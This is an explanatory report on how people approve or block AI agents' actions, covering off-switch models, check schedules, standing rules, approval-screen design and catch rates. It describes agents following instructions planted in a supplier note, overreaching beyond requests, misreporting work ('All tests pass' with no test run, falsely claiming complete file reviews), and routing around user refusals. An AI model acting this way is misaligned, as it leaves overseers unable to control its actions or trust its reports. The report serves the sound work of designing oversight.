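Horvitz gives each choice (doing nothing, asking or acting) one value if the user has the goal and another if she doesn't, and weights the two by their probabilities. Acting is best if she wants the appointment, because it saves her a question, but if she doesn't want it, asking is usually less annoying than acting. The program therefore does nothing below one probability threshold, acts above a higher one, and asks in between. The thresholds depend on the situation, so if an unwanted calendar would interrupt a user who is concentrating on something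 else, LookOut should need a higher probability before it acts.

If the user didn't answer LookOut's question, it timed out and no appointment was made, so asking passed the do-nothing test. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact day of a meeting, it could also show the relevant week instead of asking, and let the user choose. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when the user's goal is uncertain. An agent can do the same by saving an email as a draft, or by archiving messages it isn't sure it should delete.

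LookOut's question was easy to answer, because a user knows whether she wants an appointment. The finance manager may know what she wants but not notice that the agent has attached the wrong spreadsheet. Horvitz's calculation accounts for how much a question bothers the user, but it has no separate term for how often she gives a wrong answer.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) centres on the quality of the person's judgement. It models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Switching off has a value of zero.

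Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that an action is worth $10 to the person and a 10% chance that it costs her $50. Acting at once is worth $4 on average. If she always judges correctly, waiting for her decision is worth $9 on average, because she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

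Suppose the person stops only half of the bad actions and also 40% of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 × $10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × $50 = $2.90, so the robot does better by acting. The rule for asking is the same comparison, with two possible outcomes and a cost for the question.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the child is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting over the best alternative:

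**Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)**

Here E[π′] measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value to her rises. Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is the better choice when Δ is positive. The robot's uncertainty is a reason to wait only to the extent that the person's answers follow the action's real value. If she approves or rejects at random, E[π′] is zero and waiting can't help.

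The result also depends on the robot judging its own uncertainty accurately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. In their game, the robot can bypass the person if it expects her judgement to be worse than its own, but an approval gate removes that option.

### Where to check a long task

An agent may carry out dozens of steps, and a mistake near the start can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when users should stop to check an agent's work during such a sequence. They began by watching eight people supervise agents on five tasks, including booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

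The participants usually followed the same cycle. They confirmed whether the result looked right, and if it didn't, they went back through the steps to diagnose where the first error occurred, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a model that minimises the user's time. Suppose she has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is:

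**T[i, j] = confirm(j) + P(no error) × best(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + best(m − 1)]**

The sum covers every step m between i + 1 and j, and "best" is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. If step j is right, the user continues from there. If it is wrong, she spends time finding and correcting the first error, waits for the agent to redo the work, and continues from the last correct step. The calculation starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next check from each earlier step.

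In one five-step example, the agent gets the steps right with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and each confirmation, diagnosis and redo takes one unit of time. The agent would complete the task without a mistake only 32% of the time. A user who has verified step 1 should check after step 2, after step 3, and then not until step 5. More checks would take more time than they saved, while with fewer the user would spend too long finding and repairing mistakes.

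Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. Most of the saving came from tasks with an early error, which took about 29% less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

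These times come from paired trials in which the agent always made a mistake. When an agent makes no mistakes, intermediate checks only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller, especially with more reliable agents. The trials compared intermediate checks with a single check at the end, the usual practice in the agents the researchers reviewed, not with approving every step.

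A more serious problem is that, in the model, the agent can always redo a step that went wrong. The model minimises time, and the user checks each step after the agent has carried it out. If step 3 sends the accounts to a stranger, a check after step 3 is too late, and the harm has almost nothing to do with the time it takes to send another email. The model could also give a highly reliable agent a schedule with no check near its most dangerous step. Zhou and colleagues recognise that their model counts only time, and suggest that future versions might include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A sensible design would require confirmation before any step that nobody can undo, and use a schedule like theirs for the rest.

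### Rules that users set in advance

Products often leave users to turn these criteria into standing rules. In August 2026 Yan tested how well this works with 113 people who had no professional background in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

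Some participants approved or rejected every action. Others had an automated reviewer, a model that let eight actions run and referred the other ten to the participant. The rest set four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
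|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The automated reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, so the 53.9% reflects their decisions, not the model's.

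The rules protected so little mainly because most of them left the decision to the user when the agent proposed an action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 individually, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

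Broad categories explain part of this. A user who wanted the agent to book a ride to the airport couldn't set spending to "never", and "allow" would also have let it buy the lounge pass. But every action in the scripted day that accessed private information was overreach, so setting that category to "never" would have stopped the overreach without blocking any appropriate action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for it, while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable because they didn't know what the agent would propose later. It also meant that they had to judge each request when it came with a specific and plausible purpose, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Some participants had said before the simulation that the agent should never take a particular action, but when the agent requested that action under an "ask" rule, they approved it in 24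 of 56 cases.

It is less clear why this group approved more overreach than people who answered every request. The comparison is uneven, because participants who had chosen "never" didn't see those requests and might have rejected them, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even with every automatic block counted as a rejection, 60% of the overreach in this group ran, compared with 40% among people who answered every request. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since this group answered fewer requests. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

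The experiment has other limits. The actions were scripted, no real money or data was at stake, and a session took about eleven minutes. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone. In the original random sample, the gap between that group and the people who approved every action was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 people in that sample had set rules. Overreach is also not always harmful. Among people who approved each action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the call.

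Yan suggests building narrower rules from what users repeatedly approve. If the finance manager keeps approving emails to the auditor, the software could offer to allow emails to that address while still asking about new addresses. Before she chooses an "ask" rule, it could also show her examples of actions she would have to confirm. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short veto window.

A rule also works only if the software can identify the actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts tools by their names, descriptions and input formats, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of tools that should have been blocked but could run without review to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.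 It did not help with tools that the classifier had misclassified with high confidence.

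## What the approver is shown

Even when a gate stops the right actions, the approver can judge them only from what is on her screen, and a request can be accurate in every detail without giving her enough information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent checking a firm's supplier invoices against its accounts. The user tells it that the firm's outside auditor may receive "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

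The user would probably approve the agent's request to email the file to the auditor. She allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is ordinary. But the file contains rows she said not to share, and the request doesn't show where the file's contents came from. She could find out by opening the file, but the request gives her no reason to.

An approver can see some violations in the request itself. If a payment is going to a prohibited recipient, for example, highlighting the recipient may be enough to expose the violation. Hossain and colleagues call the invoice case a cumulative violation, because a person can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. To catch violations of this kind, the approver also needs to see some of the history.

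### Commands that hide their effects

Coding agents often ask a person to approve a command whose text may reveal little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the cases, and users had turned on automatic approval in 80. People chose to publish these reports, so the counts don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

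One approval prompt showed the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code setup.py contains. The command `cargo build`, which compiles a program, can be just as misleading. If the project uses a malicious package, the build can read the user's private login key and change system settings, while the prompt shows only `cargo build`.

Long commands can be equally hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked the coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a script that also checked for errors and searched the file afterwards. Codex offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, the part of the script that makes the change, but accepting would also have let it edit other files later without approval.

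### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better screen helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer answered 12 requests, half of which broke the user's stated limits, for 960 decisions in total. The requests came from tasks of up to 12 steps involving email, shared documents and purchasing.

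The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The last interface contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the combined effect of the agent's steps. In the invoice case, it stated that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the log entries that supported this statement but left the volunteer to decide whether the action broke the user's limits.

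| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

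Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, volunteers who saw the combined effect approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The evidence for a time saving of about 5 seconds is slightly stronger, with an interval that just excludes zero.

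Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The log interface introduced the user's instructions and the agent's history at the same time, so the experiment can't show which helped more.

Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several files, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests, whether they saw the log or the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better. Half of the requests were unsafe, a far larger share than most approvers would see at work, where attention can fade over many harmless prompts.

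### Faster checks and false confidence

A well-organised display can also make people faster and more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing trace, a step-by-step account of its work with screenshots. Many found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two. In another task, the agent had to compare the cost of aquarium passes and daily tickets. In six attempts, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Only three participants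 noticed this.

The third study tested a new display by having participants judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The display listed the task's requirements and marked each with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the evidence for it.

Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants, and the interval for the time saving includes zero.

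Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The display made the agent's account easier to read, but the marks were based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green mark.

A sensible-looking process can mislead people in a similar way. In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the steps, compared with 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The two designs were tested on different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants also valued the list because, unlike the flowchart, it could show what the agent had failed to find.

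### Checks that could not reveal the error

People can do a lot of checking without getting the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had warned participants that those tests covered only basic functions.

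Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 usable tasks with a hidden defect, but obtained evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they didn't recognise what the evidence meant. They fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks.

In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

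Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the code, so the difference doesn't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

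Skill and the type of defect mattered too. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall result is not a general catch rate.

Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that giving the user final approval is not enough to make her responsibility meaningful. They suggest that software could explain what a passed test establishes and point out untested requirements. For example, before the agent sends report.csv, the screen could show that the totals add up but that no test has checked the file for individual invoices.

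### Why the facts should come from a separate record

An agent's summary is a convenient source for an approval screen, but it omits most of the work and may be wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' closing reports with the software's logs in 5,115 real coding sessions and found that a report mentioned, on average, about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and listing them all would make the report as long as the log.

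False statements are a bigger problem for an approver. One report stated "All tests pass" although the log contained no test run, and another described an upload that the agent had never made. Having a second model check the reports may not be enough. In a sample of 99 statements, a person found 63 that the log did not support, and the second model accepted 37 of those. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of verdict, so it doesn't show how often reports are wrong.

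The further an agent departed from its plan, the more closely its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. Someone who approves a plan at the start and reads only the report at the end may therefore find a large departure hard to see.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on reviewing sets of files. All the files fitted within the models' working memory, and reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. The agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. If an agent tells the finance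 manager that it has checked every invoice, her screen should therefore show the software's record of which files the agent opened.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps such a record outside the agent. It logs each tool call with its actual details and tracks which files the agent used to make other files. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor compares the combined effect with the user's limits and classifies it as allowed, a violation or unknown. In a test on 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown. It also raised 5 false alerts on 120 harmless actions.

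Participants in the four-interface experiment saw only correct statements from the monitor, so they never had to deal with its mistakes. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could itself cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. They recommend testing whether people notice wrong or incomplete summaries.

Software can also let the agent run a command that changes files, then ask the user to approve the results before they become permanent. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, the software that stores and retrieves files, that works this way. It holds all changes in a separate area and lists what each command created, altered or deleted. If the user never responds, the original files stay unchanged.

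The new filesystem was tested on 11 small projects in which a routine command secretly destroyed files. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten. When it used the filesystem, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, including the deletion of a folder of source code, but the user could still have rejected them. No users took part, so it is unknown how many would have noticed. The filesystem also can't take back a sent email or make an agent forget a password it has read.

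### What to show, and what it costs

These results support five rules for an approval screen. The costs in seconds below come from the four-interface experiment.

| What to show | In the invoice case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own limits, word for word | "Summary totals only" | A line to read, and the user must have stated the limit |
| The exact action | The file name and the auditor's full address | About 7 seconds more than a short description |
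| The combined effect | The file contains raw rows, and the auditor would receive them | About 5 seconds less than reading a full log, but software must track how files were made |
| Facts from a separate record | The log entry in which the agent copied the rows | About 24 milliseconds of computing per check, and the work of recording every tool |
| Gaps in the evidence | No record of where one column came from | More questions for the approver, or more blocked work |

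The user's limits should include those she sets while the agent is working. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several requests, and the agent then continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit behind those refusals. An approval screen could show earlier refusals beside the new request, though this would give the user more to read. The study recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action.

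A statement of the combined effect needs careful wording. Even a harmless file of totals comes from raw invoice rows, because the agent has to add them up. If a cautious approver reads only that the file "was built from" those rows, she may reject it even though it follows her instructions. She needs to know whether the agent copied the rows into the file or only used them to calculate the totals.

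Showing gaps in the evidence can hold up harmless work when the record is poor. In one test, Hossain and colleagues removed part of the monitor's information and blocked every action it classified as unknown. The agent then completed only 76.7% of its harmless tasks. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. This lets more useful work continue but gives the approver more requests to answer.

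The fullest screen is therefore not worth its cost for every request. In the earlier example, 1 proposal in 1,000 is harmful and would cost $5,000, while a harmless one is worth $20. If the experiment's rates held in ordinary use, replacing the short description with the combined effect would prevent an extra $1.54 in losses per request. It would also cost $1.45, made up of $1.17 from additional rejections of harmless actions and 28 cents in reading time, if the approver's time costs $60 an hour. For a type of action where 1 proposal in 100 is harmful, the fullest screen would prevent about $15.40 in losses at a cost of about $1.44.

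## How often approvers catch a bad action

Approvers can approve a harmful action even when every relevant fact is on their screen. How often they reject one depends heavily on how many requests they have already answered and whether they expect trouble. In recent tests, catch rates ranged from about two-thirds, in a game where people were looking for threats, to about 5% late in a long coding session.

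### Why people approve bad proposals

One reason is automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's suggestion too readily, even when rested and unhurried. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes a study in which pilots often followed a route-planning computer's risky suggestions when it failed to consider where dangerous weather was heading. Olson expects people who can't judge a machine's action either to accept it blindly or to interfere when the machine is right. At an approval gate, blind acceptance lowers the catch rate, and mistaken interference raises the false rejection rate. The bias also appears with AI agents. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when someone had tampered with the agent helping them.

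Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many requests, nearly all of them harmless. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic acknowledges that its own default made users click "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention. Zhong and colleagues report that without automatic approval, some users would have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

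Fatigue also makes approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that someone who keeps approving the same kind of action may be tired of being asked and not want the action. Yan suggests that software should offer new standing rules based on what users repeatedly approve, but such a rule could permanently allow actions that a user approved carelessly because they were tired.

### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

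Hospital doctors face a similar decision when software warns them that a drug they are prescribing is dangerous in combination with another drug the patient takes. They can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies of drug-safety alerts, found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

Prescribers often override even the most serious warnings. Over two years at the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, they overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. The software showed only about one such alert for every 110 prescriptions, so the number of these alerts alone is unlikely to explain the high override rate, although other kinds of alert may have worn the prescribers down.

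Many overrides are good decisions. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where prescribers overrode 60% of them. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. In the 23 studies under review, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

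A doctor who overrides an alert may still act on its warning. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). Their most common stated reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those reasons were true, the alert had helped in most of these cases, but a doctor in a hurry might pick the first plausible reason on the list.

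The rates at which doctors override hospital alerts can't be used as catch rates for an approval gate. A doctor is responding to a warning about their own prescription, which they have usually thought about already, while someone approving an agent's command has to raise the objection themselves and may be seeing the command for the first time. The hospital figures still show that trained people will click past most warnings, even with patients' lives at stake, if most warnings don't change what they should do.

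### Why rare targets are easy to miss

A warning sign is weaker evidence of harm when harmful commands are rarer. Suppose 80% of harmful commands contain an unfamiliar web address, and so do 5% of harmless ones. If a third of all commands are harmful, a command with an unfamiliar address has about an 89% chance of being harmful. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful, that chance falls to about 1.6%. An approver who investigates every unfamiliar address will then find more than 60 harmless commands for each harmful one, and she will probably learn to ignore the warning sign.

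Approving a command because it is probably harmless is a mistake if the possible harm is serious. If a harmful command costs $5,000 and a harmless one is worth $20, approving a command with a 1.6% chance of harm has an expected loss of about $80 against an expected gain of about $20. The approver should stop it or investigate. But she learns the opposite from experience, because approving such commands works out well more than 98% of the time. She may also never learn about the exceptions if the damage appears weeks later or somewhere she doesn't look.

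People do much better when bad commands are common and they know it. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught about two-thirds of them. Players missed only 11.7% of the most obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer.

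Some players got high catch rates by rejecting almost everything. About 35% caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt. Wauters cautions that threats are rare in everyday work and that the players knew they were taking a test.

### Thirty pilots and eight descents

Pilots can also miss errors that are neither rare nor buried among hundreds of requests. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested cockpit automation that needs the pilot's consent before it acts. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (air traffic control's instructions on matters such as route and altitude). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct what the automation proposed.

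Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong, such as one that tells the pilot to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the automation carries out the clearance but does less or more than the pilot expects, or does it in an undesirable way.

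The pilots often failed to notice the conflicts and so let the actions go ahead. They did worst with implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Time pressure made them worse at noticing conflicts.

Olson gives an example of automation doing too much. If a 757 pilot selects a different landing runway, the flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction, which would require a new descent plan. But if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway, the old limits still apply. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, and the aircraft can then miss an altitude that the controller assigned.

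Pilots in highly automated cockpits look at particular instruments to confirm that the automation is doing what they asked, so they are less likely to notice an action they didn't request. Overreach by an AI agent is also an action the user didn't request. If a finance manager asks an agent to email the accounts to her auditor, she will probably check the auditor's address and the file name, but she is less likely to look for a second recipient.

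According to a research review that Olson cites, people under time pressure use less information, consider it less deeply and tend to stick to one strategy. An approval gate with no deadline gives the approver time to think, but she may still hurry because she wants the agent to finish.

Olson describes further results from a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment. In one version, the software automatically loaded each clearance into the aircraft's systems. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to a higher altitude. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to diagnose a fault in the autopilot. Software that fills in every detail for an approver could likewise leave her less aware of what she is approving. Poor screens also contributed. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened a page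 with the information they needed still missed the error.

Too much trust in automation doesn't fully explain why approvers miss bad actions. In the doctoral thesis *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in the automation. Making approvers more suspicious of a machine may therefore not help them find its mistakes. They also need to know what it is likely to do and what to check.

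### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published a much larger test in August 2026, this time with a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

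The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. An automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, which is enough to work out all four combinations:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

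The testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer alone. A second check was most necessary for the commands the reviewer allowed, but testers caught only about 5% of those, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Six commands are too few to estimate the 5% rate precisely.

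Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. People who approve commands quickly might also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so differences between testers could explain part of the drop.

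Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they didn't read the prompt, didn't understand the command, or understood it and thought it didn't matter. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and each would need a different remedy. Fewer prompts might help people who had stopped reading, but people who didn't understand the command would need a clearer description.

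### How far the result applies

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. Some may have had a sensible reason to approve a command that deletes files, since it may destroy nothing of value in a test environment. Someone responsible for a project has more reason to be careful. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused a harmful code change that an AI agent proposed to a public software project in July 2026.

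Other features of the study could have inflated its catch rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes are often harder to recognise. People at work might therefore do better or worse than 13.6%.

Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the study can't show whether the testers who caught it would also catch the next one. If every tester had a 13.6% chance of catching any given command, a person who saw five would have a 52% chance of catching at least one. If instead 13.6% of testers would catch every such command and the others none, that chance would stay at 13.6%. In the second case, an employer could find the careful people and give them the important approvals. The study also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer blocked harmless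 commands.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study while announcing that automated review would become the default for several of its paid plans. Willison reports that about a month earlier Cat Wu of Anthropic had said the main risks with this mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The evaluations may have been complete by then, so the remark doesn't show that the company had decided the answer in advance. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to result from chance. But Anthropic's choice of commands and test environment could have affected its size, so a replication by researchers with no product to sell would be valuable.

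Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to grade the harm and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This supports the experiment's result with evidence from people doing their own work. However, users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen manual approval for riskier tasks. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

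None of these figures covers years of experience with agents. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the critical judgement that oversight requires, and that developers leave nearly all of the oversight to users. They draw on research into other kinds of automation. If they are right, catch rates could fall further as people forget how to do the work they are approving. But experience might also teach people which of an agent's actions deserve attention.

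### Why catch rates differ so much

People did far better in several other tests, all of which contained a much larger share of bad requests:

| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, screen with the exact details | Half | 56.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Wauters, browser game | About a third | About two-thirds |
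| Anthropic, coding session | One planted command per session | 13.6% |

Rarity probably explains part of the difference, but Yan's session was also short, and each request described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. People didn't need technical knowledge to see that the agent shouldn't announce on social media that they were travelling, and 79% of those asked to approve each action blocked that post. In the coding test, people had to read a command and work out what it would do.

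The bad requests also differed in what made them bad. Yan's overreach included the call to the airport, which many people may have welcomed. Excluding that call, people who had to review every action blocked about 68% of the overreach. Their catch rate was higher, but they also rejected about 6% of the actions that their tasks required.

To measure the effect of rarity alone, researchers would have to show people the same commands in the same setting and vary only the share that is harmful. Until they do, designers should be wary of a high catch rate from a test with many harmful commands.

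People's feelings about a gate can't replace such a test. Yan's participants reported a high degree of control under all three arrangements, including the standing rules, which blocked the least overreach.

### What an approval rate can show

Companies can easily measure how often users approve an agent's requests, but they can learn almost nothing about how often users catch harmful ones from an approval rate such as Claude Code's 97%. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, an approver who stopped every harmful request and nothing else would approve 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points less than someone who approved everything.

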